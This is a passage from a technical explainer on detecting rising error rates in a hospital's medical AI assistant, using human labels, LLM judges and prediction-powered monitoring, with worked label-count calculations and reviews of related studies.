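The timing of the crossing gives an idea of how severe the shift was. If the model ran at its nominal risk for 200 steps, the next 80 steps raised the average over all 280 by the whole tolerance, so the risk during those 80 steps must have averaged 280/80 = 3.5 tolerances above nominal. With the medical assistant's tolerance of 5 points, the risk would rise from 20% to 37.5%, which is about twice the increase that the hospital is worried about, from 20% to 29%.

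Suppose the medical assistant had exactly this larger shift and its error rate then stayed at 37.5%. By step 450, when GPT-4.1 helped to raise the alarm, its running risk would be

20% + 17.5% × 250/450 = 29.7%

and by step 530 it would be 30.9%. The monitor would thus wait until the running risk was about twice as far above nominal as the hospital tolerates, with or without a predictor. Part of this wait comes from the 200 good steps and the rest from the margins on the two risk estimates.

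Saving 80 steps with GPT-4.1 would still be useful. At 20 labels and 1,000 questions a day, 80 steps take four days, and in that time the assistant would give about 700 more wrong answers than at its nominal error rate.

The test contains little evidence about smaller shifts such as the rise to 29%, where the delay formula suggests that a predictor helps more.

### Questions that a related model got wrong

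The hard questions were chosen because a Qwen model had failed them, and three of the five predictors belong to the same family. Those three probably failed on many of the same questions, and when a predictor gives the same wrong answer as the monitored model, the monitor's software counts that answer as right. The Qwen predictors might therefore do better on ordinary traffic than they did here, and some of GPT-4.1's lead may come from belonging to a different family. The selection is still realistic in one respect, since questions that are hard for an assistant are often hard for its judge too.

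The selection also makes it unclear what kind of shift this was. Zhang and colleagues call it a prompt shift, and all the questions came from the same benchmarks, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B presumably failed more often on some benchmarks than on others. Keeping only its failures would therefore change the mix of subjects as well as the difficulty. It would probably also raise the share of questions whose official answer is wrong, because a capable model that answers those correctly is marked as failing.

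Answer keys took the place of human graders in this test. A key is instant and gives the same verdict every time, whereas physicians disagree with each other. Suppose the hospital's physicians give the wrong verdict on 5% of answers at random, in both directions. An error rate of 20% then looks like 23%, and 29% looks like 31.1%:

0.29 × 0.95 + 0.71 × 0.05 = 0.311

The apparent rise shrinks from 9 points to 8.1, which leaves it 3.1 points above the tolerance instead of 4. The number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of this distance. If the nominal risk is known exactly and the shift is present from the start, the tuned bound needs about 1,800 labels instead of 1,070. The predictor can't fix this, because the monitor corrects the predictor's judgements towards whatever the physicians decide.

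Zhang and colleagues allowed a high chance of error, 20% in the running risk alone, which made every alarm faster. For a shift present from the start, the delay is proportional to ln(1/δ₁), so a hospital that allows only 2.5% waits ln 40 / ln 5 = 2.3 times as long. At the 20% setting, the medical assistant would need about 470 labels instead of 1,070, or about 380 instead of 880 with a judge at a correlation of 0.6. The judge saves the same 18% of labels at both settings, so the percentages in Zhang and colleagues' results may carry over to a stricter monitor better than the step counts do.

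### A medical model that receives other questions

The second language-model test is closer to the hospital's problem. The monitored model was MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google with about four billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter to save memory. Zhang and colleagues started with medical questions and gradually added questions from another domain. The predictor was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model.

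They plot the lower bounds on the running risk and the average time to alarm, and describe the results as consistent with the first test, in which the predictor led to an earlier alarm. They do not name the other domain or state the alarm times, the model's error rate in each domain, or the final share of new questions. The test therefore supports the claim that the monitor can work under a domain shift, but the hospital cannot use it to estimate how many labels it would need.

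The choice of predictor probably also made the task easier. The monitored model specialized in medicine and the predictor was a general model, so when questions moved away from medicine, the predictor may well have become more useful just as the monitored model got worse. At the hospital, the new questions would come from another branch of medicine, perhaps a rare one, in which the judge could be as weak as the assistant. If the judge's correlation with the physicians fell from 0.6 to 0.3 in the new traffic, using the judge would save only about 10 labels out of 1,070.

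### Poor predictors and sudden shifts

Zhang and colleagues tried some harder conditions only on images. Their basic image test added more and more noise to small photographs that a neural network classified. The risk passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 800 with labels alone and at about step 760 with a predictor, so the predictor cut the delay after the crossing by 20%. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor raised no alarm during the test, although it had the same unlabelled images.

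When the predictor was deliberately made inaccurate, the adaptive monitor took about as long as one that used labels alone, and the monitor with a fixed weight could take longer. This agrees with the variance formula. It is also reassuring for a hospital that doesn't know how good its judge is, because with the adaptive weight, a bad judge mostly just wastes computing.

Zhang and colleagues report that the monitor "can quickly detect the shift" when the shift is sudden, both on images and on the language-model questions, but they show curves without stating detection times. Sudden shifts matter because, according to the formula, a judge can slightly delay the alarm when the rise is very large. An image experiment gives indirect evidence about this. It varied the window, the number of past steps from which the monitor learns its weight, under both sudden and gradual shifts. The predictor shortened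 the time to alarm for most window lengths, but not all. Zhang and colleagues chose their 60-step window from this experiment, so a different length might suit language-model traffic slightly better.

The predictor also helped when the noise rose and fell again, and when labels arrived only at some of the steps. In two other tests, the monitored model acted as its own predictor, with a squared loss based on its confidence. On images, the alarm then came at about step 760 instead of about step 790. The second test used a simulated radio receiver. Each block of data gave its decoder one symbol with known content and 32 with unknown content, and the alarm again came earlier on average. This arrangement needs no separate predictor, but the hospital could not simply copy it for a chatbot that writes paragraphs.

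### Later tests by others

All these results come from one research group. The closest thing to an independent check is *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* from GLIDE, a Python library with a separate implementation of the monitor. It tests that implementation on simulated right-or-wrong verdicts in 100 batches of 160, with 40 human labels per batch, and repeats each simulation 250 times.

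When the simulated risk stayed at 30%, below a limit of 35%, the monitor almost never raised a false alarm, although its settings allowed a 20% chance of one. With a naive method that computed an ordinary confidence interval for each batch, the chance of a false alarm passed 20% before the hundredth batch. A simulation at 35% would have been a stricter test of the monitor, because its guarantee has to hold even when the risk is exactly at the limit.

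The simulated risk then jumped by 12.5 to 22.5 points after 25 healthy batches. At every jump size tested, the monitor with a judge caught the jump more often and sooner than the monitor with labels alone. This supports Zhang and colleagues' main finding, but under favourable assumptions. The simulated judge had a correlation of 0.85 with the true verdicts, so it agreed with them on about 93% of answers before the jump, and its quality never changed. The smallest jump was also larger than the medical assistant's 9 points.

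Simulated verdicts cannot show how well Zhang and colleagues' monitor works on real writing, and there seems to be no published test of it on free-text answers graded by people. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses text from an AI scribe in clinical use, which drafts notes for clinicians. Its monitor repeatedly updates an estimate of how the data have changed and bets on that estimate. On three real datasets, it detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed estimate, at the same rate of false alarms. But it tests for any change in the data, harmful or not.

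*Who Drifted* reports the closest test on free text, which uses the betting version of prediction-powered monitoring. The data are 1,498 assistant replies from the HelpSteer2 collection and 1,498 summaries of online posts. A cheap model judge scored every text, and a stronger model judge, in the role of the physician, scored a random 30%. In each run the monitor received a stream of 1,200 texts, and after the first 300 the quality fell in one topic only. For HelpSteer2 this was the helpfulness of replies to creative requests. The bad replies were ones that the strong judge had scored low and the cheap judge high, so the cheap judge missed the errors that the monitor had to detect.

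Even so, the monitor detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs on the replies and 56 of 60 on the summaries. It raised no false alarms in the 60 runs per dataset in which nothing had changed. This is useful evidence that a few trusted scores can correct a misleading judge on real text. It is weaker evidence about patients or other users, because the trusted scores came from the strong judge, which is also a model, and a decline that did not show up in its scores would not have been counted.

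These detections depended on monitoring each topic separately. A single monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild version of the decline, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the texts. Separate monitors detected it with the same number of scores from the strong judge.

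## Deciding how many conversations to label, and which

So far the hospital has labelled about 20 conversations a day, chosen at random. It can change both how many it labels and how it chooses them. Labelling more would let it detect smaller rises in errors, while the method of choosing determines whether its estimate is right on average.

### Labels for a single check

Suppose the hospital wants to check just once whether the error rate is above a fixed limit of 25%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing if the true rate is 29%. Statisticians call the second figure the *power* of the test. The gap between 29% and 25% must cover 1.645 standard errors for the first condition and another 0.842 for the second, so the number of labels is

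n = σ² × ( (1.645 + 0.842) / 0.04 )²

where σ² is the variance of one label, 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.206. This gives about 800 labels, or 53 hours of a physician's time.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend such formulas to studies that use a predictor. Their formulas are for two-sided tests, which look for changes in both directions and would need about 1,010 labels here. The hospital only worries about a rise, so the one-sided figure applies. With a judge, the smaller variance of the weighted estimate replaces σ². At a correlation of 0.6 and with 15 unlabelled conversations per label, the variance falls by 0.36/(1 + 1/15), or 34%, and the hospital needs about 530 labels. At 20 labels a day, the check takes 27 days instead of 40, which saves 13 days. In those 13 days, the assistant would have given about 1,200 more wrong answers than at its nominal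 rate.

The number of labels needed depends much more on the size of the rise than on the judge, because it is proportional to the inverse square of the rise.

| True error rate | Labels alone | Labels with a judge at correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 11,900 | 7,900 |
| 27% | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 29% | 800 | 530 |
| 35% | 140 | 90 |
| 50% | 25 | 16 |

To plan this way, the hospital needs the judge's correlation before it has the labels. Chen and colleagues calculate it from the share of wrong answers the judge catches and the share of right answers it approves, both of which a pilot can measure. The correlation also depends on how often the assistant errs. A judge that catches 72% of wrong answers and approves 88% of right ones has a correlation of 0.60 when the assistant's error rate is 29%, and 0.57 when it is 20%. An estimate of the savings based on a pilot from the healthy period would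 therefore be slightly too low.

If the limit is the nominal risk plus 5 percentage points, instead of a fixed 25%, the number of new labels needed also depends on the uncertainty in the nominal risk. The check without a judge needs about 910 new labels if the hospital has 5,000 labels from before release, and about 2,080 if it has 1,000. With fewer than about 620 pre-release labels, no number of new labels gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

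### What continuous monitoring costs

The figure of 800 holds only if the sample size is fixed beforehand and the results are checked once. Monitoring involves repeated checks, and the calculation has to account for all of them.

*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) gives a bound that covers every moment up to conversation T. It contains the term ln(ln(T)/δ), where a bound for a single moment would have ln(1/δ). With δ at 5% and a month of 30,000 conversations, this term rises from 3.0 to 5.3. The number of labels needed for a given margin grows roughly in proportion, so it would be about 1.8 times as large.

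The ratio is similar in the medical example. With a known limit of 25% and a false-alarm limit of 2.5%, the tuned monitor detected the rise to 29% within about 1,070 labels roughly half the time. This should be compared with a single check that has an even chance of detecting the rise, which needs about 490 labels at the same false-alarm limit, and not with the 800 labels that give 80% power. Continuous monitoring thus needs about twice as many labels as a single check with the tuned bound, and six times as many with the one-line formula, but the hospital doesn't have to guess when to check.

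### A judge no better than the assistant

A better judge would save more labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can replace at most half of the human labels.

The first of the proof's two steps covers every method that estimates the error rate correctly on average from a random sample of labels and a judge's right-or-wrong verdicts. None of these methods has a smaller variance than the weighted estimate at its best weight, so a label used with a judge is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without one, however many verdicts there are.

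The second step limits the correlation ρ. Suppose the judge gives each answer a calibrated probability p of being wrong. The variance that remains after using the judge is then the average of p(1 − p). If the judge turned its probabilities into verdicts by tossing a biased coin, it would disagree with the physician with probability 2p(1 − p). The remaining variance is therefore half of this error rate of the judge, e. Dividing by the variance of a label, with R for the assistant's error rate, gives

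ρ² = 1 − (e/2) / ( R(1 − R) )

If the judge errs at least as often as the assistant, e is at least R, and

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1 / ( 2(1 − R) )

The right-hand side is always below one half and approaches it only when the assistant hardly ever errs. Dorner and colleagues also show that the limit applies to a judge that gives only verdicts, if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time and no more often than the assistant is right.

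If the assistant has a 29% error rate and the judge is no better at grading than the assistant is at answering, ρ² is at most 0.30. The correlation is then at most 0.54, and the judge can save at most 30% of the labels. The correlation of 0.6 in the examples therefore requires a better judge, one that agrees with the physicians on 84% of answers, while the assistant gets 71% right. To save half the labels, the judge would have to agree with the physicians on about 88%.

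The limit might not apply if grading is easier than answering, for example because the judge sees the relevant guideline. A judge with half the assistant's error rate could in principle make each label as informative as four. The limit also assumes that the hospital picks conversations for labelling uniformly at random.

Dorner and colleagues measured savings that were mostly well below the limit. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, a label used with a judge was worth less than two labels used alone for almost every pairing of judge and model. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than its judges. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbots' replies, GPT-4 as judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Judges did better when they gave probabilities instead of verdicts. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly exceeded a factor of two when judging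 Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it applies equally to a strong judge and a strong assistant.

The limit is much lower when the judge and the assistant make the same errors. On yes-or-no questions, a judge that can work out the answer only when the assistant can makes each human label worth at most 1.125 labels, a saving of about 11%. A hospital that uses the same model as assistant and judge, and gives the judge no extra information, should expect savings closer to 11% than to 50%.

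### Topics with only 20 labels

With 800 labels, the hospital can estimate the judge's best weight well. If it spreads them over 40 topics and estimates each topic separately, it has 20 labels per topic, and the small-sample problem that Mani and colleagues identified becomes serious. Their split procedure estimates each weight from only 10 labels. The table gives the resulting estimate's variance as a percentage of the variance from labels alone, calculated with their formula for normally distributed labels and an unlimited supply of verdicts.

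| Labels in the topic | Useless judge | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125% | 118% | 98% |
| 20 | 111% | 103% | 79% |
| 40 | 105% | 97% | 71% |
| 100 | 102% | 93% | 67% |
| Best weight known | 100% | 91% | 64% |

The useless judge does harm because its verdicts will by chance appear related to the labels, and the procedure then gives the judge some weight. Splitting the labels roughly doubles the number needed before a weak judge helps. At a correlation of 0.3, the number rises from 14 to 27.

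Mani and colleagues advise deciding beforehand how good the judge might plausibly be, then computing which method works best across that range. In their worked example for right-or-wrong labels, no method was best across the whole range with 20 labels, but the tuned weight was with 50.

Another solution is to learn about the judge from other topics. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) use the labels from all tasks except one to fit a curve that predicts human scores from the judge's scores. They apply the curve to the remaining task, then use that task's labels to correct the curve's average error. If the curve fits the task badly, the estimate gets noisier, but the correction still removes the bias.

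They also prove that adjusting the scores with a straight line cannot beat a well-chosen weight. Stretching or shifting all the scores leaves their correlation with the labels unchanged, so only a curve can raise it. If a judge marks answers only as right or wrong, it gives just two possible scores, and any curve through two points can be replaced by a straight line. The hospital therefore needs a judge that gives graded scores to benefit from a curve.

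Even with a right-or-wrong judge, the hospital can take the weight from other topics, so it doesn't have to use any of the topic's 20 labels to estimate the weight.

Emmenegger and colleagues used the method to test whether models answer election questions differently when users mention their race or party. In each of 72 comparisons, five people scored each of 40 pairs of answers. GPT-5-mini was the judge. Translating its scores gave narrower intervals, especially with few labels. They couldn't check how often these intervals contained the true value, because nobody had labelled the remaining pairs. In a separate test that treated one model's scores as the truth, intervals with a tuned weight missed the true value too often in small samples. Fixing the weight at 1 after the translation largely avoided this and hardly changed the average error.

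The curve may not fit the hospital's new field, because it comes from familiar topics and the judge may differ from physicians in a different way on unfamiliar ones. Emmenegger and colleagues have a second version that blends in a curve from the topic's own labels, but it needs more labels to work well.

### Why complaints are a poor sample

Prediction-powered inference assumes that labels are missing purely by chance, as Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) explain in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*. Whether a conversation has a label must not depend on the question or the quality of the answer. A hospital that labels only the conversations users complain about violates this condition.

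Suppose users complain about 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. If 20% of answers are wrong, a day's 1,000 conversations produce 40 complaints about wrong answers and 16 about right ones. Physicians who review only the conversations with complaints will therefore find that 71% of the answers are wrong. Using these labels to correct the judge's average doesn't remove the bias. If the judge is equally accurate with and without a complaint, the corrected error rate is about 41%, twice the true rate.

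A monitor that looks for changes can be misled if the exaggeration changes, though a constant exaggeration might not matter much. Suppose the new field brings the error rate to 29%, and patients there find mistakes harder to recognise and complain about only 5% of them. The day's complaints now concern, on average, 35.5 wrong answers and 14.2 right ones. Wrong answers still account for 71% of complaints, and the number of complaints has fallen from 56 to about 50, so the hospital might conclude that the assistant had improved slightly.

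Labels don't all need the same chance of selection, as long as the hospital knows the chances. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the estimate

R̂ = (1/N) Σ ( gᵢ + (ξᵢ/πᵢ)(Zᵢ − gᵢ) )

Here N is the total number of conversations. As in the betting monitor, gᵢ is the judge's verdict, Zᵢ is the physician's label and ξᵢ is 1 if the hospital selects conversation i for labelling. The probability of selection, πᵢ, can now differ between conversations. A conversation with a 1-in-50 chance of selection counts 50 times if it is selected, so on average every conversation counts once. The probabilities must all be above zero, and software has to make the random choice, because nobody knows the probabilities if physicians pick whatever looks interesting.

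With this formula, the hospital could label 20% of complaints and 1% of everything else, which would take about 21 labels a day at the old error rate. The estimate would be right on average, but without a judge its variance would be about 1.7 times that of a uniform sample of the same size, because four out of five wrong answers draw no complaint and each of those sampled counts 100 times. A uniform sample is therefore better for measuring the error rate, though reviewing complaints is still a good way to find answers that need correcting.

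### Reusing labels from different traffic

The hospital may also have labels from last month, when users asked a different mix of questions. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, give a formula that adjusts both for the change in the mix and for unequal chances of having a label:

risk now = E_old[ (p_now(x) / p_old(x)) × (ξ / π(x)) × Z ]

The average is over the old traffic. The first factor gives a question more weight if questions like it have become more common, and the second is the same adjustment for selection as before.

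Suppose the weak field made up 10% of last month's questions and makes up 30% now. Last month's random sample of 800 labels showed an overall error rate of 23%. The hospital now gives each label from the weak field a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3 and each of the others a weight of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The reweighted estimate is 29%, which the hospital can compute before physicians label any new conversations. The unequal weights add noise, so the 800 old labels give about the same precision as 550 new ones.

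This works only if the assistant errs as often on a given kind of question as it did last month. Revised medical guidance or an update to the assistant would break this assumption, which Ulichney and Coston point out cannot be tested directly with the available data. They designed the method to predict how a model will perform in a new setting before it is deployed there. On records from intensive care units, the method tracked the true risk better than methods that corrected only for the change in patients or only for the missing labels.

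The formula also requires the old labels to cover every kind of question in the new traffic. If the weak field is entirely new, p_old is zero there and the weight would be infinite. The old sample contains no questions from that field, so software that doesn't check for missing coverage reweights only the familiar questions and reports 20%.

A field that was very rare last month is almost as bad as one that was absent. If it held one in 1,000 of last month's questions, a random sample of 800 labels had a 45% chance of containing none. If the sample contained exactly one, that label has to represent 30% of the current traffic, and the estimated error rate is 14% if the model answered that question correctly and 44% if it didn't. The hospital can detect both situations from the unlabelled traffic by counting how many labelled questions resemble each group of new ones, but it can fix them only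 by labelling some of the new questions.

### Dividing the labels among topics

A uniform sample of the current traffic will include the new field, but how many labels that field gets varies by chance. A *stratified* sample takes a fixed number of conversations from each stratum, such as a medical field, and weights each stratum's result by its share of the traffic. Software can count those shares without human labels, so chance variation in the sample's mix of strata no longer affects the estimate.

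Stratifying only modestly reduces the number of labels needed to estimate the overall error rate. After the shift, the variance within the two groups of questions averages 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.187, compared with 0.206 overall, so a single check needs about 720 labels instead of 800. Moving some labels towards the weak field, where answers vary more, reduces the number only to about 710.

In 2024 Fisch and colleagues combined stratified sampling with prediction-powered inference, giving the judge a separate weight in each stratum. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) shows why one weight for all the data can be inadequate. In its example, a predictor rises with the true value in one half of the data and falls with it in the other. The overall correlation is zero, so the best single weight is zero and the predictor goes unused, although using it in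 only one half can reduce the variance by up to 16%. A medical judge could similarly be informative about drug doses and misleading about rare diseases.

Separate weights for each stratum do not usually raise a label's value above the factor-of-two limit. Dorner and colleagues treated the 57 subjects of MMLU as strata. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, a label was worth more in most subjects than overall, but less than two labels in every subject. Even when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, a label was worth more than two in only 6 subjects.

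The better reason to stratify is to find harm that the average hides. If a stratum with 5% of the traffic goes from a 20% error rate to 50%, the overall rate rises by only

0.05 × 30 = 1.5 percentage points

to 21.5%. The risk is then still within tolerance, so an alarm on the overall rate should stay silent. A check on the field alone needs only about 25 labels to detect that its rate is above 25%. A uniform sample would need 500 labels to include 25 from that field.

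If all the traffic consists of 20 such fields, those 500 labels are enough to check each one. But with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each field, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 64%. Dividing the 5% among the fields raises the requirement to about 53 labels per field, or 1,060 in total. That is only a third more than the 800 for the overall check, and it can catch failures that the overall check would miss. In *Who Drifted*, separate monitoring caught the mild decline in one topic.

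The hospital can also give extra labels to one field that looks suspicious. A field with 5% of the traffic would normally get 40 of 800 labels. Giving it 160 increases the variance of the overall estimate by about 12%, which seems acceptable, but giving it 400 increases the variance by about 76%.

### Labelling where the judge is unsure

Zrnic and Candès let a model's uncertainty determine which conversations to label. If the judge is nearly always right about drug doses, checking those verdicts reveals little. The variance of their estimate is

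(1/N) × ( Var(Z) + E[ (Z − g)² (1/π − 1) ] )

To keep the variance of the estimate small, the hospital should label each conversation with a probability proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on that kind of conversation, √E[(Z − g)² | x]. The hospital doesn't know this size, so it has to estimate it from the judge's stated confidence or with another model trained to predict the judge's errors.

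In this example, a judge errs on 16% of answers overall. It errs on 5% of answers in the 70% of conversations it rates as easy, and on about 42% in the rest. The hospital can label one conversation in 16. The rule then selects an easy conversation with a probability of 1 in 25 and a hard one with a probability of about 1 in 9. The table compares this with uniform sampling, using the judge at full weight. In the last column the uncertainty scores are reversed, so the conversations rated easy are those where the judge errs most.

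| How the hospital chooses | Variance if the uncertainty is right | Variance if it is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 100% | 100% |
| By uncertainty | 77% | 197% |
| Half and half | 82% | 128% |

Good uncertainty scores cut the variance by almost a quarter, but reversed ones double it, because very few labels then go to the hard conversations, where the judge makes many errors. Questions from a new medical field could plausibly cause such a reversal if the judge is confidently wrong about them. Mixing in uniform sampling gives up a little of the gain and avoids most of the loss. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports a real case where sampling by uncertainty did worse than uniform sampling. It proposes estimating how good the uncertainty scores are and choosing the mixture accordingly.

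Zrnic and Candès report saving over 80% of the labels in their experiments on surveys, census data and proteins. But that figure compares their method with one that uses no predictor, so it includes the labels that a predictor would save even with uniform sampling.

Sfyraki and Wang separated the two effects by rerunning Zrnic and Candès's published code on the same post-election survey and changing only the mixture of the two sampling rules. The original experiment weighted the uncertainty rule and the uniform rule equally. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, uniform sampling was about as good as the mixture and often better.

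Their experiments are stronger evidence against the uncertainty rule than their theory is. They study an algorithm that sets the labelling probability before receiving the current conversation, and they prove that this probability settles at the highest value the budget allows. This is expected because more labels always help and the algorithm cannot distinguish easy conversations from hard ones. The proof doesn't rule out a gain from good uncertainty scores, but the experiments suggest that such scores are hard to get when a model has to learn them from the same scarce labels.

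Nearly uniform sampling also suits a monitor because labels that had a small chance of selection get large weights, which widen the monitor's bounds. The hospital could sensibly choose most conversations uniformly within each field, reserve some labels for fields that look new, and try uncertainty scores only after checking against past labels that the scores predict the judge's errors.

### Labels that arrive late or in batches

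A physician may take days to return a label. If every label arrives ten days late, the alarm also comes ten days late. With an error rate of 29%, the assistant gives about 900 more wrong answers during those ten days than it would at its nominal rate. The false-alarm guarantee still holds as long as the delay is independent of the verdict.

In practice it often will. A physician can approve a clearly correct answer at once, but may want to consult a colleague before calling one wrong. Suppose that 90% of the labels for right answers arrive within a day, but only 50% of those for wrong answers. An error rate of 29% then looks like

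0.29 × 0.5 / (0.29 × 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.9) = 18%

which is better than the nominal rate. The hospital can prevent this by waiting until it has every label for a day's sample before it adds any of them to the monitor. If a few labels never arrive, it can count those answers as right in the alarm calculation. That can delay an alarm but can't cause a false one.

The hospital should also fix Monday's weight for the judge on Monday, before it looks at the judge's verdicts on that day's traffic. By the time Monday's labels arrive on Thursday, it has already seen those verdicts.

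Gaps in the physicians' schedule can also bias the sample. If they work only on weekdays and label each day's conversations that same day, weekend conversations never get labeled, and those conversations may come from different patients with more urgent problems. Software can save a random sample of the weekend's conversations for Monday. With 7,000 conversations and 100 labels a week, the hospital would select one conversation in 70 each day, including weekends.

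The hospital could save up its labelling time and check 800 labels at once every 40 days. Each check would use only labels from current traffic, so a low error rate in the past wouldn't delay the alarm. If the error rate rises to 29% at a random moment, the next check is 20 days away on average and has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Allowing for repeated misses, the average delay is about 30 days. A betting test that uses 20 labels a day needs about 45 days, even with a nearly ideal bet and no earlier period of low error to overcome.

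A steady supply of labels is much safer when the rise is large. A jump to 50% takes about 26 labels to detect, or less than two days at 20 labels a day. With periodic checks, the hospital would wait 20 days on average, while patients received about 6,000 wrong answers beyond the nominal rate. Each check also has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the risk is exactly at the limit, so the chance of at least one false alarm over the nine checks in a year could be as much as 37%. The hospital could combine the two methods, labeling a few conversations every day to catch sudden failures and running a larger check every few months to catch slow decline, provided that it splits its allowed false-alarm probability between them.

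## Telling a worse assistant from a changed judge

The judge grades every answer within minutes, so the hospital's staff will use a dashboard to watch the share of answers it flags as wrong. If that share rises, the assistant may be making more mistakes, the judge may be grading an unfamiliar kind of question badly, or the judge may have changed because its vendor updated the model or a colleague edited its instructions. A hospital that guesses the wrong cause may switch off a sound assistant or dismiss a real decline as a problem with the judge.

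### What a judge-only dashboard shows

Take the judge from the earlier examples, which catches 72% of wrong answers and also flags 12% of right ones. When the assistant errs 20% of the time, this judge flags 0.20 × 0.72 + 0.80 × 0.12 = 24% of answers. A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, corrects for the judge's known error rates:

error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

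Here the correction gives (0.24 − 0.12)/(0.72 − 0.12), or 20%. The table shows the results of applying it, with the same old rates, to several hypothetical changes. When a change adds a new field, that field makes up 30% of the questions.

| What happened | Share flagged | Corrected with old rates | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 20% | 20% |
| Assistant errs half the time in the new field | 29.4% | 29% | 29% |
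| The same, and the judge catches only 40% of wrong answers there | 24.6% | 21% | 29% |
| Assistant errs 20% of the time in the new field, but the judge flags 30% of right answers there | 28.3% | 27% | 20% |
| No new field, but a new judge catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 17% of right ones | 29.6% | 29% | 20% |
| Assistant errs half the time in the new field, and a new judge catches 60% and flags 9% | 23.8% | 20% | 29% |

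The dashboard looks almost the same whether the assistant gets worse or a stricter judge replaces the old one. It barely changes in two of the cases where 29% of answers are wrong. The correction doesn't help, because it depends on rates that no longer hold, and dividing by 0.60 makes any error in the flagged share two thirds larger.

A monitor with fresh human labels gets the last column right on average in every row, because each day's labels measure the current judge's errors on current questions. But it may take weeks to raise an alarm, while the dashboard jumps on the first day and someone has to decide how to respond.

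The fresh labels also help with that decision by showing whether the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate have changed. If neither has, the rise on the dashboard is real. Checking this takes time, because 20 labels a day contain only about six wrong answers at a 29% error rate. In the third case, the overall catch rate falls from 72% to 55%, and the hospital would need roughly 30 wrong answers, or five days of labels, to notice the drop with moderate confidence.

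### Judges are better in some fields than in others

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* includes studies that compared judges with human experts. Agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied substantially between tasks. The studies also used different judges and grading rules, so the subject may explain only part of the variation.

A more informative comparison keeps the judge and the grading rule fixed and changes only the questions. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models uphold research integrity, did this with five ways of framing a request. Three people labelled 200 answers for each framing. They agreed least with the judges on covert requests, but they also agreed least with each other on those, so some of the judges' apparent errors there may be cases with no clear right answer.

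A model judge's agreement with humans sometimes differs little between domains. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), GPT-5-nano chose the more helpful of two answers to questions about engineering and about cooking. It agreed with individual human annotators on 62–78% of the engineering questions and 62–80% of the cooking questions. The annotators agreed with each other on 69% and 77%, respectively. However, the study had only 60 items per domain, too few to reliably detect a 10-point difference, and the annotators needed no expertise in either subject.

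A judge can also become less accurate because the assistant has improved. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model. They used olympiad-style mathematics problems, which older models solved 17–26% of the time and newer ones 42–50%. Every judge trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers. The judges were also less accurate on questions that were not in their training data. A hospital that upgrades its assistant should therefore remeasure its judge's error rates, especially if it trained the judge on the old assistant's answers.

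### Better corrections still need fresh labels

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) improves on the simple correction by estimating three numbers together: the assistant's error rate, the judge's catch rate and its false-flag rate. It chooses the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most likely, but keeps the judge's two rates within ranges computed from the labelled answers. If the hospital has 200 labels and a 20% error rate, about 40 of the labelled answers are wrong, and the range for a catch rate of 72% is roughly 64–80%.

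These limits add a little bias but remove more noise. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that treat all the data as one group. When Shen and colleagues grouped the data by the judge's confidence and let the judge's rates differ between groups, the error was up to about 30% lower than with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

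The method assumes that the labelled answers come from the same source as the answers graded only by the judge. A random sample of this month's traffic satisfies this even if the judge has just changed, but last month's labels may not. In the case where the catch rate falls to 55%, a range of 64–80% excludes the true value, and collecting more verdicts from the judge would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Fresh labels therefore matter more than the choice of formula. For the alarm, the prediction-powered estimate is safer, because the false-alarm guarantee depends on the estimate being right on average. The method of Shen and colleagues could suit a monthly report, where a small bias does less harm.

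### Fixed answers that only the judge can move

Fresh labels can show that the judge's error rates have changed, but not whether the judge or the questions caused the change. An *anchor set* can separate the two. The current judge regularly rescores this set of fixed answers, which have fixed human labels. *Who Drifted*, by Yitao Li, combines an anchor set with the stratified monitor described earlier.

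That monitor uses a cheap judge on every item and a strong judge on a random sample. Scores run from 0 to 1, but here 1 is best. The monitor runs 30 e-processes, one for each combination of six topics and five grading criteria. Each tests whether the average score for its combination has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 10%, each process must reach a wealth of 30/0.1 = 300 before it raises an alarm.

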